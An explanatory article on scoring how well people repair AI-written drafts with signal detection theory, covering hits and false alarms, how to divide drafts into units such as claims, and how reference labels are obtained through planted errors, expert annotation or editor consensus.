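# Signal-Detection Scoring of Human Repairs to AI Drafts

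## What is scored when a person repairs an AI draft

Signal-detection scoring of repairs measures how well a person edits text or code that an AI system wrote. A scorer divides the AI's draft into small units, such as sentences or factual claims, and decides independently of the editor which are right and which are wrong. The scorer then records what happened to each unit in the person's final version. Some errors will be gone, others will remain, and occasionally a correct unit will have become wrong. From these counts, the scorer calculates two numbers using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint or uncertain signals. The first number measures how well the person's changes separate wrong units from right ones, and the second measures how reluctant the person is to change anything.

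The method is part of research on reliance, which means what people do with AI output rather than how much they trust it. Most measures of reliance suit edited drafts poorly because they come from experiments in which the AI gives one short piece of advice and the person either takes it or does not.

### Measures built for yes-or-no advice

Under the usual definition, from *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), a person relies appropriately on an AI when they can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice and act on the difference. A doctor who spots an AI's wrong diagnosis but signs it off anyway is not relying appropriately. On this view, over-reliance is keeping AI content that the person should have changed, and under-reliance is changing or discarding content they should have kept.

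A year later, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into two ratios. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing the AI's verdict. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use an initial answer, because the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation immediately and either follows or overrides it.

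Both schemes, like most of the field, need advice that is either right or wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views of appropriate reliance. All three code both the advice and the final decision as 1 or 0. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

Editors usually haven't written their own version before they see the AI draft, so there is no first answer for comparison. Correcting an error is also harder in a draft than in a two-option decision. A loan officer who overrides a wrong "approve" necessarily makes the right decision, because "deny" is the only other option. An editor who notices a wrong figure still has to find the right one, and may well put in another wrong figure. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the final answer matches neither the person's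 first answer nor the AI's advice, because they consider these more a matter of collaboration than of reliance. That exclusion is sensible for hotel reviews, but it would leave out a good deal of editing.

A draft can also be partly right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, object that two common measures assume an answer is either right or wrong: the rate at which people agree with an AI and the rate at which they switch to its answer. People reading a long answer may accept its general direction but doubt a particular fact, or use one sentence and discard the next, so what they rely on can be as small as a word or as large as a topic.

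### A summary with twenty claims

Suppose an AI system summarises the annual report of Norvik, a fictional maker of industrial pumps. The summary contains 20 factual claims, 15 right and 5 wrong. An employee edits the summary before it goes to investors.

| Claim in the draft | Company report | Final version | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew 12% | 8% | 8% | Error corrected |
| Net debt fell to €140 million | €104 million | €104 million | Error corrected |
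| The new plant is in Poland | Portugal | Portugal | Error corrected |
| The dividend is €0.45 a share | €0.54 | €0.45 | Error left in place |
| Norvik has 3,100 employees | 3,400 | 3,300 | Changed to another wrong value |
| Operating margin was 11.2% | 11.2% | 10.6% | Right claim made false |
| Sales in Asia were flat | Flat | "Asian sales were level with last year" | Harmless rewording |
| Norvik opened two service centres | Two | "Norvik added two service centres" | Harmless rewording |
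| Twelve other claims | Same as the draft | Same as the draft | Left untouched |

The margin figure went wrong in an ordinary way: the editor glanced at the previous year's column and "corrected" 11.2% to 10.6%.

A single label for the whole draft, "accepted" or "rejected", cannot record that the editor over-relied on the AI for the dividend and under-relied on it for the margin, both on the same page. "Accepted" fits better than "rejected" because 13 of the 20 claims went through word for word, but it leaves out the four errors the editor noticed and acted on.

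Neither the share of claims changed nor the change in accuracy separates the errors a person fixed from the errors they introduced. The editor of the Norvik summary changed 7 of 20 claims, or 35%. An editor who corrected all five errors and reworded two other claims would also score 35%, as would one who left every error in place and made seven true claims false. Comparing accuracy before and after is somewhat better because it accounts for whether claims are right. The Norvik summary went from 15 right claims to 17 because the editor fixed three errors and introduced one. A person who fixed two errors and changed nothing else would also have finished with 17, without introducing any errors.

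Real edits look much more like the Norvik summary than like a verdict. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes how people revised 50 marking guides that a language model had drafted for judging software fixes. The median revision amounted to 14% of the original content and the largest to 70%, and no guide needed a complete rewrite. The revisers removed superfluous requirements from 31 guides and corrected errors or fabrications in only 9, which is a good reason not to treat the amount of editing as the amount of error.

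Doctors behave similarly. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) gave nine eye surgeons AI-drafted answers to patients' questions about cataract surgery. When the surgeons could edit the text directly, they changed 34 of 144 drafts, mostly by cutting. One draft began by stating that no needle goes into the eye during the operation. A surgeon changed that sentence to say the opposite but kept the start of the explanation that followed, so the reply rejected the AI's answer while reusing some of its text.

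### Signal, noise and the readiness to respond

In the basic case of signal detection theory, someone listens through headphones for a faint tone in a steady hiss. Some trials have the tone (the signal) and others have only hiss (the noise), and on each trial the listener must respond or stay silent. Responding is a hit if the tone was there and a false alarm if it wasn't. Staying silent is a miss if the tone was there and a correct rejection if it wasn't.

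In signal-detection theory, a signal is whatever the person ought to respond to. In an edited draft the signal is the error, and the editor responds by changing something. A hit is a wrong unit that the editor corrected, and a miss is a wrong unit whose error survives. A false alarm is a right unit that the editor made wrong, and a correct rejection is a right unit that is still right at the end. In the Norvik summary, 17 of the 20 claims are easy to classify: three hits, one miss (the dividend), one false alarm (the margin) and twelve correct rejections. How the headcount and the two rewordings are classified depends on whether the scorer counts only successful repairs and harmful edits (strict scoring) or any change at all (broad scoring).

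The theory is useful for its account of why people make mistakes. Each claim in a draft raises some doubt in the editor. Wrong claims raise more doubt on average, but some correct claims raise more doubt than some wrong ones, because a true figure can be surprising and a false one can look ordinary. The editor changes the claims that raise more doubt than a personal threshold and leaves the rest.

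The result then depends on two separate things, sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity is the difference between how much doubt wrong claims and right claims typically raise. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), a study of people working with automated classifiers, notes that at zero sensitivity signal and noise are indistinguishable. The criterion is the level of doubt at which the person acts. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes it as a tendency to favour one response over the other. A person with a high criterion makes few edits of any kind.

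Editors can improve their discrimination by checking claims against a source, but not just by becoming more suspicious. If the employee at Norvik is told to be more suspicious, they will lower their criterion and may catch the dividend error, but they will also "fix" a few more figures that were right, so hits and false alarms rise together. Given the company report and time to check each number against it, the same employee will catch more errors and spoil fewer true claims, because checking helps them tell false claims from true ones.

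One of the eye surgeons described such a criterion, which was to edit the draft only where they strongly disagreed with it. The draft told patients to wait one week before washing their hair, while the surgeon's own advice was two weeks. The surgeon noticed the difference but left the line unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". If one week is an error, this was a miss that came from the criterion, since the surgeon had detected the difference. Whether it is an error is harder to decide, because surgeons at the same hospital gave patients different intervals for other things.

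Experiments on yes-or-no advice show how easily greater acceptance of advice can be mistaken for a better ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. In the hotel-review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues gave some participants highlighted words as an explanation of the AI's verdict. Relative AI reliance rose from about 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which was not a statistically significant drop. They concluded that people were not simply following the AI more often, because self-reliance would then have fallen significantly too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern with written explanations. Acceptance of correct advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the overriding of incorrect advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, again not significantly. But this paper also tests whether explanations changed acceptance by different amounts for correct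 and incorrect advice. It finds no evidence that they did, and warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

The second reading is safer, because a significant change in one rate beside a non-significant change in the other does not establish that people discriminate better. The two experiments measured slightly different things, and either could have missed a small real gain in discrimination. Testing for a gain requires combining both rates in one calculation, as the formulas for sensitivity and criterion do.

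### Why both kinds of error count

It is tempting to score editors on hits alone, since catching errors is what they are there for. Under that rule, though, the best policy is to change everything. An employee who altered all 20 claims in the Norvik summary would have acted on five errors out of five, and could have done it without opening the company report. Insisting that a hit be a successful correction makes the trick harder but leaves the incentive where it was, because no change ever costs anything. (Scoring false alarms alone has the opposite flaw: the perfect editor is one who never touches the draft.)

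Schoeffer and colleagues work through an example with yes-or-no decisions. An AI gives ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong. A person who overrides all ten fixes the three errors but makes the seven correct ones wrong, so accuracy drops from 70% to 30%.

An editor's net effect on a draft depends on the ratio of right to wrong claims. The Norvik draft has 15 right claims and 5 wrong ones, so an editor who corrects 60% of the errors and spoils 20% of the right claims fixes three and spoils three, for no net gain. If only one of the 20 claims were wrong, an editor who fixed it would break even by spoiling a single right claim. As the AI improves, its drafts contain fewer errors to fix and more right claims to spoil, so a score that ignores false alarms becomes less informative.

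### Where the method comes from

Few parts of this method are new. Proofreading researchers have long planted errors in texts and counted how many their readers caught. People who evaluate grammar-correction software worked out how to compare an original sentence, a corrected one and a reference correction, edit by edit. Post-editing research studies the most similar task, in which translators correct machine translations, though much of it measures how much labour the machine saved rather than how good the translator's judgement was.

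Scoring a person's repairs is easy to confuse with scoring the draft, because the two use similar terms. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) scores AI-drafted replies to patients by comparing them with replies that clinicians wrote themselves. Material the clinician would have to delete counts as a false positive, and material the clinician would have to add counts as a false negative. Both are the AI's mistakes, whereas a false alarm in the scoring of repairs is the editor's mistake.

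*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) extends the analysis of error-spotting to the supervision of AI. Laws and ethical guidelines increasingly require a human to oversee AI in high-risk uses, and Langer and colleagues argue that such oversight works only if the human reliably detects errors, which they take to include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They split that ability into sensitivity and response bias, which is a person's tendency to report an error given some perceived evidence of one. They point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one there is no fact about which outputs were unfair. The same holds for any draft whose faults are partly matters of opinion. Langer and colleagues' argument is conceptual and covers detecting and reporting errors. An editor must also repair them, and may do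 so wrongly.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct application to drafts. It sets out the theory behind a commercial test of how well people work with an AI assistant. In one type of task, software inserts errors into an AI draft, the candidate checks the draft, and a signal detection model scores the corrections. Peh and colleagues observe that a test scoring only hits rewards suspicion, so they also include true but surprising statements that candidates must leave alone. They have tried their grading rules only on simulated candidates.

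## Dividing a draft into units

The Norvik summary was already divided into 20 claims. Real drafts are running text or code, so the scorer has to decide where each unit begins and ends. That decision matters most for false alarms, because it determines how many correct units an editor could spoil.

### Words, lines, sentences and claims

The smallest unit in common use is the token, which is a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Software splits the text into tokens at spaces and punctuation, so two scorers with the same software get the same tokens. Felice and Briscoe (2015), in *Towards a standard evaluation method for grammatical error detection and correction*, chose tokens because they give a stable unit of comparison and let the scorer count the parts of the text that were already correct.

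Tokens work well as units for spelling and much of grammar, but some errors don't sit in any one word. Chodorow, Dickinson and colleagues (2012), in *Problems in Evaluating Grammatical Error Detection Systems*, give the example "The book in my class inspire me", which a writer could repair by changing either "book" to "books" or "inspire" to "inspires". If the writer had also misspelled the verb as "inpire", replacing it with "inspires" would fix two errors. Chinese is harder to divide into words because it puts no spaces between them. Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, explain that a wrong guess about word boundaries can make a scorer misidentify or miss an error, while scoring by single characters loses grammatical information.

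The obvious unit for code is the line. Version-control tools already compare files line by line, so a scorer can list the units with no extra work. This unit works well for a fault confined to one line, such as ">" in place of ">=". But one statement can span four lines, and an automatic formatter can move every line break without changing what the program does. Blank lines and lone closing brackets are almost always right, so including them inflates the count of right units.

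Splitting a draft into sentences is also easy. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a project on exaggeration in scientific papers, splits each abstract and introduction with an automatic sentence splitter, then uses language models to pick out the sentences that state an original claim or finding. The second step is worth copying, because greetings and background remarks often contain nothing for an editor to get right or wrong. However, most sentences make several points. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), one set of 211 sentences held 521 claims, or about two and a half each. One label for a whole sentence can hide an error. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a fact-checking model may pass a three-part statement because the evidence strongly supports two parts, even though it contradicts the third.

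An atomic claim is a short statement containing a single piece of information. The usual method, popularised by the 2023 scoring tool FActScore, is to give a language model one sentence at a time, with worked examples, and ask it to list the facts. "The dividend is €0.45 a share, up from €0.40" becomes one claim about the dividend and another about the increase. Claims suit factual prose like the Norvik summary. They suit advice less well because a splitter can change the meaning by dropping a condition, as when it reduces "If the pain gets worse, you should call a doctor" to "You should call a doctor". Because an atomic claim restates the draft instead of quoting it, the scorer must record which sentence each claim came from so that edits can later be matched to claims.

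### Error spans and the missing count of right units

An annotator can also highlight whatever is wrong, from a comma to a whole clause, without first dividing the draft into units. These highlights, called error spans, suit translation and grammar, where errors vary in length, and they make errors easy to count.

An error count leaves out the rest of the text. A correct twelve-word sentence might count as one correct unit, three, or twelve. Chodorow and colleagues write that when errors vary in size, the size of non-errors is "in a sense, undefined". Without a count of correct units, we can't calculate a false-alarm rate.

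Borrowing a number from another unit doesn't help much, because the answer depends on which unit the scorer chooses. Suppose the Norvik summary has 300 words and each of its five errors sits in a single word. The editor made one harmful edit, to the operating margin. That is 1 in 15 correct claims (6.7%) or 1 in 295 correct words (0.3%). The hit rate is three out of five either way, so counting words instead of claims raises d′ and makes the editor look about twenty times more careful with correct material.

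Real data show the same effect. Felice and Briscoe rescored systems from a 2014 grammar-correction competition token by token. One system made 290 correct repairs and about 300 unneeded changes. Because it also correctly left 12,697 tokens alone, its false-alarm rate is only roughly 2%, even though its unneeded changes outnumbered its correct repairs.

Chodorow and colleagues show why non-errors are hard to count with the sentence "He is fond beer", which lacks "of" after "fond". Software that looks for missing prepositions could be credited with correctly inserting nothing at four other positions, or at none, depending on whether the scorer counts those positions as possible places for a preposition. They also describe a hypothetical system that performs at chance, flagging 12 of 40 errors and 18 of 60 non-errors. Adding 100 trivially easy non-errors, which the system leaves unflagged, raises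 its accuracy from 54% to 77%. Its hit rate stays at 30% but its false-alarm rate drops from 30% to 11%, so a system that cannot tell errors from non-errors appears to have some skill.

They advise letting the purpose determine the size of an error. If the aim is only to compare a final text with a correct one, they recommend measures based on edit distance (the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other), because these can handle errors of different lengths. If the aim is to give a writer feedback, each type of error needs separate treatment. They advise against edit distance for any measure that needs a count of non-errors, such as the false-alarm rate.

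They ask researchers to state exactly what the count of non-errors includes and to report how many cases simple rules had already identified as obvious. They also ask them to publish all four raw counts so that others can recalculate.

A scorer of human repairs can still use error spans if the draft has already been divided into claims. The annotator highlights the errors, and any claim that contains a highlight counts as wrong.

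### Counting false marks per image

Radiologists have the same problem. Someone searching a scan for lesions can mark any spot on it, and there is no fixed number of places where a lesion is absent. Radiologists use free-response ROC analysis, which does not need that number. (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots hits against false alarms as the criterion shifts.) The reader marks every suspicious spot and rates their confidence in each. A mark close enough to a real lesion is a hit, and any other mark is a false alarm. The curve plots the share of lesions found against the average number of false alarms per case. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of abnormalities outside the colon on low-dose CT scans, notes that the share of lesions found cannot exceed 1.0, but the number of false alarms per case has no upper limit.

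The textbook chapter *Empirical plots* rejects estimating the number of tumour-free places in an image by dividing the image's area by the area of a lesion. Lesions vary in size and are likelier in some regions than others, but the chapter's main objection is that clinicians do not attend equally to every part of an image. Editors similarly do not attend equally to every word in a draft. An editor checking Norvik's dividend makes one decision about the figure and none about "the" or "is", so 295 right words involve far fewer than 295 decisions.

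In free-response terms, the Norvik editor corrected 60% of the errors and made one harmful edit per draft, or 3.3 per thousand words. The scorer can calculate both figures with only the error spans marked, but doesn't get a false-alarm rate between 0 and 1, which the standard formulas for sensitivity and criterion require.

One variant restores a false-alarm rate by treating the whole image as the unit and counting only the reader's most confident false mark. For drafts without confidence ratings, the equivalent is the share of drafts in which the editor spoiled at least one claim. This measure needs many drafts per editor, and it treats a draft with one spoiled claim the same as a draft with ten.

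Free-response scoring still involves a judgement about boundaries. *FROC Curves Without Arbitrary Scoring of Marks* points out that the distance at which a mark counts as a hit is arbitrary, which makes the curve arbitrary too. For example, *Artificial intelligence software to detect small hepatic lesions on hepatobiliary-phase images* required a mark to be no farther from the lesion's centre than three-quarters of the lesion's diameter, and no more than 3 mm away. A scorer using error spans needs a similar rule for how much an edit must overlap a highlight.

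Radiology also has a method with fixed units, the region-of-interest design. As *The FROC paradigm and visual search* describes it, the researcher divides the image into regions beforehand and the radiologist rates each one. The equivalent for text is dividing a draft into claims before anyone edits it, which is the better choice when the scorer wants to calculate d′. If the draft can't be divided sensibly, the scorer can fall back on free-response counts.

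### How much depends on the splitter

Dividing a long draft into claims by hand is slow, so scorers usually leave it to a language model. The choice of splitter, meaning the model and its instructions, has a large effect. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) ran three splitters on the same 300 chatbot answers to medical questions and checked the resulting claims against medical reference texts.

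| Splitter | Claims per answer | Share of claims judged true |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 45% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 63% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 65% |

If an editor spoiled one claim in an average answer, that would be about one in 29 of the claims on FActScore's list and one in four on VeriScore's. Neither list suits these texts well. FActScore's developers designed it for biographies, and annotators found that only 14 of its 75 claims from three of the medical answers were valid. VeriScore keeps only claims it classifies as verifiable. Nine of its ten claims from those three answers were valid, but it found no claims in 44 answers across the full set.

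Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found a smaller spread on general-knowledge answers, from 5.1 to 8.7 claims per answer, and the same two faults. FActScore tended to fragment and repeat claims, while VeriScore tended to leave out context. The choice of splitter also affected GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false answers), which was 65% when it checked whole answers, 67% with VeriScore's claims, and 58% with FActScore's.

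The same splitter can also divide the same text differently from one run to the next. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two annotators working independently both judged that 24 of 300 extracted claims were not claims.

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 automatically split claims and found that only one misstated the original text and 13 made no sense without their context. But a splitter can divide the same sentence into two claims or five and be faithful to it either way. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that FActScore's lists of claims are highly complete but almost always contain duplicates.

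*MedRAGChecker* (2026) found that 12 of 50 lists split a single fact into redundant claims, but describes this as mostly harmless because its scores for whole answers do not change. Duplicates do distort repair scores, because one correction counts as two hits, or one slip as two false alarms.

There is no answer key for deciding which splitter is right. *PaperTrail* (2026), which tests claim extraction from scholarly papers, states that no dataset offers an exhaustive, authoritative list of atomic claims. Human and automatic splits also differ. In *Factcheck-Bench*, human annotators and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences.

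The practical approach is to split the draft once, have a person remove duplicates and non-claims, and use the same list for every editor, even though the list may still be debatable. Comparing false-alarm rates across studies that used different splitters requires a good deal of care.

### Claims that stand or fall together

Suppose the Norvik draft had read, "Revenue grew 12%, faster than the market's 10%, so Norvik gained market share," when revenue had actually grown 8%. The AI's one mistake makes the growth figure, the comparison and the conclusion all wrong. If each claim is scored separately, an editor who overlooks the figure gets three misses, and one who catches it and corrects all three claims gets three hits, though each editor made only one judgement. False alarms can multiply in the same way. The editor who read the margin from the previous year's column could have wrongly changed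 three correct ratios by misreading the column once.

One remedy is to group such claims. In *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators grouped the 5,755 atomic claims in 276 medical answers into 2,524 "snippets". They merged claims that listed properties of one subject, formed a chain of causes or conditions, or gave a conclusion and its premises. They kept self-contained facts separate. They also kept any lone false claim apart from the true ones around it, because a larger group might have hidden it.

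Grouping linked claims into one unit preserves the link between them. In "A because B", both halves may be plausible while the "because" is false, and splitting them into two claims leaves nowhere to record that error. When GPT-5.4 checked the claims in causal and conditional chains, its F1 score for false ones (a combined measure of how many it caught and how often the claims it flagged were actually false) was 0.30 with atomic claims and 0.39 with snippets. But when software produced the snippets, several weaker models did worse with them than with atomic claims. These tests also measured how well software checks claims, whereas an editor who reads the whole draft has the context either way.

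For scoring repairs, the main cost of grouping is that it hides partial repairs. An editor who changes 12% to 8% and leaves "so Norvik gained market share" has fixed the figure and left a contradiction behind, which is worth recording. A reasonable compromise is to merge a conclusion with its premise only when nothing else could support or refute it. If the company report states Norvik's market share, the claim about market share is a separate unit. The scorer can also tag each dependent claim with the mistake it came from, and then report original mistakes as well as wrong units. (Claims that fail together are not independent observations either, which affects the statistics when scores are combined.)

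Sometimes a correct repair makes a neighbouring unit wrong. Chodorow and colleagues give the sentence "Every day we go in the school". Once an editor changes "in" to "to", the editor can also delete "the", but deleting "the" without changing "in" makes the sentence worse. They knew of no evaluation that handled such cases and offered no solution.

### What the draft leaves out

Suppose Norvik's annual report describes a product recall that the AI's summary omits. No unit in the draft corresponds to the recall, so the scoring records no hit if an editor adds it and no miss if the editor overlooks it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that methods that split a text into claims and check each one likewise cannot measure what the text omits.

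A checklist of required content, drawn up before editing starts, lets the scorer count omissions as units. Each item is a slot, and an empty slot is a wrong unit that the editor can correct. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) uses this kind of matching to score AI answers. In one example, about 12 facts belonged in the answer and only about 5 matched something in it, so about 7 were missing. Checklists work well where a profession or regulator already specifies what a document must contain. Elsewhere, someone has to decide what was essential, and editors may reasonably disagree. The scorer must also avoid counting a filled slot twice, as both a slot and a claim.

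Another option is to treat the gaps between units as units themselves. This suits grammar, where a missing word usually belongs in one place, and it also catches false material that an editor adds. But it brings back the problem of "He is fond beer". A 300-word draft has 301 gaps, counting the two ends, and hardly any of them need an insertion. Felice and Briscoe avoid counting all the empty gaps by recording a gap only when the software or the reference correction puts a word there. But then every unneeded insertion counts as a false alarm, while leaving a gap alone never counts as a correct rejection. For missing content, the position is also often arbitrary, since the product recall could go in any of several paragraphs.

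The third remedy is to score omissions separately from the signal-detection counts. *Beyond Precision* (2026) does this for AI-written text by measuring how much of a reference list of facts the text covers, giving more weight to important facts. For editing, the score would be the weighted share of missing facts that the editor supplied.

This is probably the best default for prose. Like the checklist, it needs a reference list, but it doesn't combine two abilities in one score. An editor can be good at spotting a false figure on the page and poor at noticing that the draft omits a product recall.

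### Choosing a unit

A good unit is the smallest piece of the draft that can be right or wrong on its own and that an editor would decide on separately. In the Norvik summary, the unit is the claim, because a word like "dividend" is neither true nor false by itself and a sentence that gives three figures requires three decisions. In a spelling check the unit is the word, and in code it is more often a statement than a line.

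The scorer should fix the units before seeing any edits. Someone who has seen the final version will tend to draw boundaries around the changes, so a heavily edited paragraph becomes ten units and an untouched one stays whole. The number of right units would then depend on what the editor did, and two people who edited the same draft would have false-alarm rates with different denominators.

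## Deciding which units were wrong to begin with

Once the list of units is final, each unit needs a reference label, a judgement made independently of the editor about whether the unit was right or wrong in the draft. The label determines how an edit is scored, so a wrong label can make a good edit count as a bad one. Scorers get labels by planting errors themselves, asking experts to find the AI's own errors, or seeing which units several other editors change.

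### Planted errors

Planting errors is popular because natural ones are hard to collect. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which builds a test for software that detects false statements, reports that natural errors are infrequent, turn up unpredictably, vary between models and cost a lot to annotate. Whoever plants an error, by contrast, knows exactly where it is. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a project on false statements in peer reviews, two experts checked 1,161 real conference reviews against the papers and found 20 false statements. At that rate, collecting 100 would mean checking about 5,800 reviews.

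Peh and colleagues plant errors only in the task where candidates check an AI draft, because errors in every task would make every score partly a measure of checking. When they instructed the model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, it refused in all five runs and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planned error. They now let the model reply honestly and have a separate program insert the errors afterwards. The program adds unsupported claims, such as a share buyback that isn't in Norvik's annual report, and removes relevant facts, such as the product recall (which would need a slot on the scorer's checklist). Published studies find both types of error common in machine-written summaries.

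Even when the scorer knows where an error is, a correct repair doesn't guarantee that the person found it. In simulations, a model corrected every error when given both the faulty draft and the source. A candidate who can paste both into an AI assistant could do equally well without reading either.

The larger doubt about planting errors is whether they resemble natural ones. In *Mycelium*, a review of tests for detecting false statements by language models, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn that good performance on artificial errors does not necessarily carry over to natural ones. They are writing about software, but people could have the same problem. An editor who has learned to look for swapped digits may not notice a conclusion that the source doesn't support.

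Errors can also look real without being representative. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators judged faulty programs, some written by students and 196 by a language model. They mistook 84% of the model's programs for human work and rated its errors as more plausible than the students' (4.27 versus 3.78). But about two-thirds of the model's bugs were faulty conditions or boundaries, while 28% of the students' programs fell into a catch-all "other" category. The model's bugs were tidier than the students', which raised their plausibility ratings.

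One compromise is to set up conditions in which the AI is likely to make its own mistakes. Belikova and Rykov describe tests that withhold information the model needs or use questions it is likely to get wrong. A scorer could remove two pages of Norvik's annual report before asking for the summary. The resulting errors would be genuine, but mostly of one kind, and someone would still have to find them.

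### The units nobody planted

The scorer knows that the units with planted errors are wrong, but other units may be wrong too, because the AI makes errors of its own. If the scorer assumes that every unplanted unit is right, an editor's fix to one of the AI's own errors will count as a false alarm.

Suppose a scorer planted the five wrong claims in the Norvik summary and never checked the other fifteen. When the editor changed the operating margin from 11.2% to 10.6%, the scorer recorded a right claim made false. Now suppose that, unlike in the original example, the annual report gives 10.6% and the AI had misread it. The draft then had six wrong claims and fourteen right ones. For the same edits, the editor's hits go from 3 of 5 to 4 of 6 and the false alarms from 1 of 15 to 0 of 14, so the editor no longer appears to have damaged the draft.

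Unplanted errors distort the scores of careful editors most. Suppose a set of drafts contains 500 unplanted claims, ten of which are wrong. A careful editor fixes eight of the ten and introduces errors into two correct claims. If all 500 are labelled correct, the editor is charged with ten false alarms, eight of which were repairs. A careless editor who notices none of the ten errors gets ten correct rejections. Only 2% of the claims are mislabelled, but false alarms are also rare, so a few bad labels can account for most of them.

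The obvious precaution is to check the whole draft against its source before planting any errors, but this check takes some of the labour that planting was supposed to save.

### Expert annotation of natural errors

Experts can label the errors that an AI actually made, which removes doubt about whether the errors are realistic, but they miss many of them. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked the errors in machine translations of news articles and then reviewed a set of existing marks. Translators who reviewed their own marks added 30% more errors in Chinese–English and 41% more in English–German. Those who reviewed a colleague's marks added 59% and 55% more, respectively, and deleted 25% and 21%.

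Two translators working separately also marked quite different text. Their character-by-character agreement was between 0.31 and 0.35, where 1 means identical marks. After both made a second pass, it rose only to between 0.36 and 0.39.

Some of this disagreement is only about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov compared individual annotators' marks with the majority view of the other annotators on the same texts. Agreement was 0.29 when they required the boundaries to match exactly and 0.65 when they compared the marks character by character. Dividing the draft into claims beforehand avoids most boundary disagreements, because annotators then only have to say whether each claim is right.

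They may still disagree about that. *Compositional Sequence Labeling Models for Error Detection in Learner Writing* (2016) reports that trained annotators can differ even on how many errors a text contains. Chodorow and colleagues describe an experiment in which two trained professionals filled in prepositions missing from well-formed sentences and agreed only 75% of the time. When the same two people marked preposition errors in learners' writing, a grammar checker's measured precision (the share of its flags that were real errors) differed by as much as 10% depending on whose marks the researchers used. Factual claims with a source, such as Norvik's dividend, should be easier to agree on because anyone can look them up.

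### Consensus among editors

A scorer can also infer labels from what other editors changed. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied professional translators correcting machine translations. It first had three translators correct each text, then labelled a span a minor error if two of them had changed it and a major error if all three had. These translators took no further part in the study, which matters because an editor who helps set the labels is partly marking their own work.

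The rule filters out one person's whims, but it measures how many people notice an error, and some serious errors are easy to overlook. Suppose a draft gives Norvik's dividend as €0.45 when it was €0.54. Both figures look plausible, so three editors who never opened the annual report would all leave the error in place, and it would be labeled right by consensus. If a fourth editor looked up the dividend and fixed it, that correction would count as a false alarm.

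As a rough check on this, Sarti and colleagues also planted 13 errors by hand, for example by negating statements and changing numbers. The consensus spans covered fewer than two-thirds of them. I would therefore be wary of consensus labels for anything an editor has to look up.

 

Edits are an even weaker guide to what was wrong when only one person made them. In code, a line that a programmer changed in a bug fix was not necessarily wrong. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020), four participants independently labelled the changed lines in each of 3,498 bug fixes. Most of the changes were related changes to things such as tests and documentation, rather than part of the repair itself.

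### Errors with several good corrections

Norvik's dividend has one correct value, but a clumsy or ungrammatical sentence usually has several good repairs. To handle this, Felice and Briscoe group corrections by the error they fix. In their example, one annotator changed "This machines is designed for help people" to "These machines are designed for helping people", and another changed it to "This machine is designed to help people".

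The sentence has two errors, and each annotator fixed both. The mismatch between "this" and "machines" can be fixed by making everything plural or everything singular, and the verb can be corrected to "for helping" or "to help". Only one fix can be used for each error, but either fix for the first works with either fix for the second, which gives four correct sentences. An older scoring program compared each answer with one annotator's complete set of corrections at a time. It gave "These machines are designed to help people" a precision of only 0.67, although the sentence is correct.

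Felice and Briscoe also mark an error as "required" only if every annotator corrects it. For scoring repairs, this suggests recording a miss only when an editor leaves a required error in place. But under this rule a single annotator's oversight makes a real error optional, and each added annotator makes an oversight more likely. Riley and colleagues' translators missed a lot on a first pass, so annotators should review their marks before anyone applies the rule.

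Grouping also takes human effort. When Felice and Briscoe automatically grouped corrections that overlapped, they had to exclude sentences that needed human knowledge, which left 711 of 1,312. They also accept that a correction may be valid even if it matches nothing on the list. A person therefore has to check any repair that isn't on the list before it counts as wrong.

### Graded errors and matters of taste

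Competent people sometimes disagree about whether a unit is wrong. Chodorow and colleagues recommend considering fractional counts in these cases. Suppose eight of ten surgeons say the cataract advice to wait one week before washing one's hair is wrong. An editor who changes it gets 0.8 of a hit and 0.2 of a false alarm, and one who leaves it gets 0.8 of a miss and 0.2 of a correct rejection. The fraction is the share of judges who object. Severity weights account separately for how much harm the error would do, since everyone may agree that a comma is misplaced even if it does little harm.

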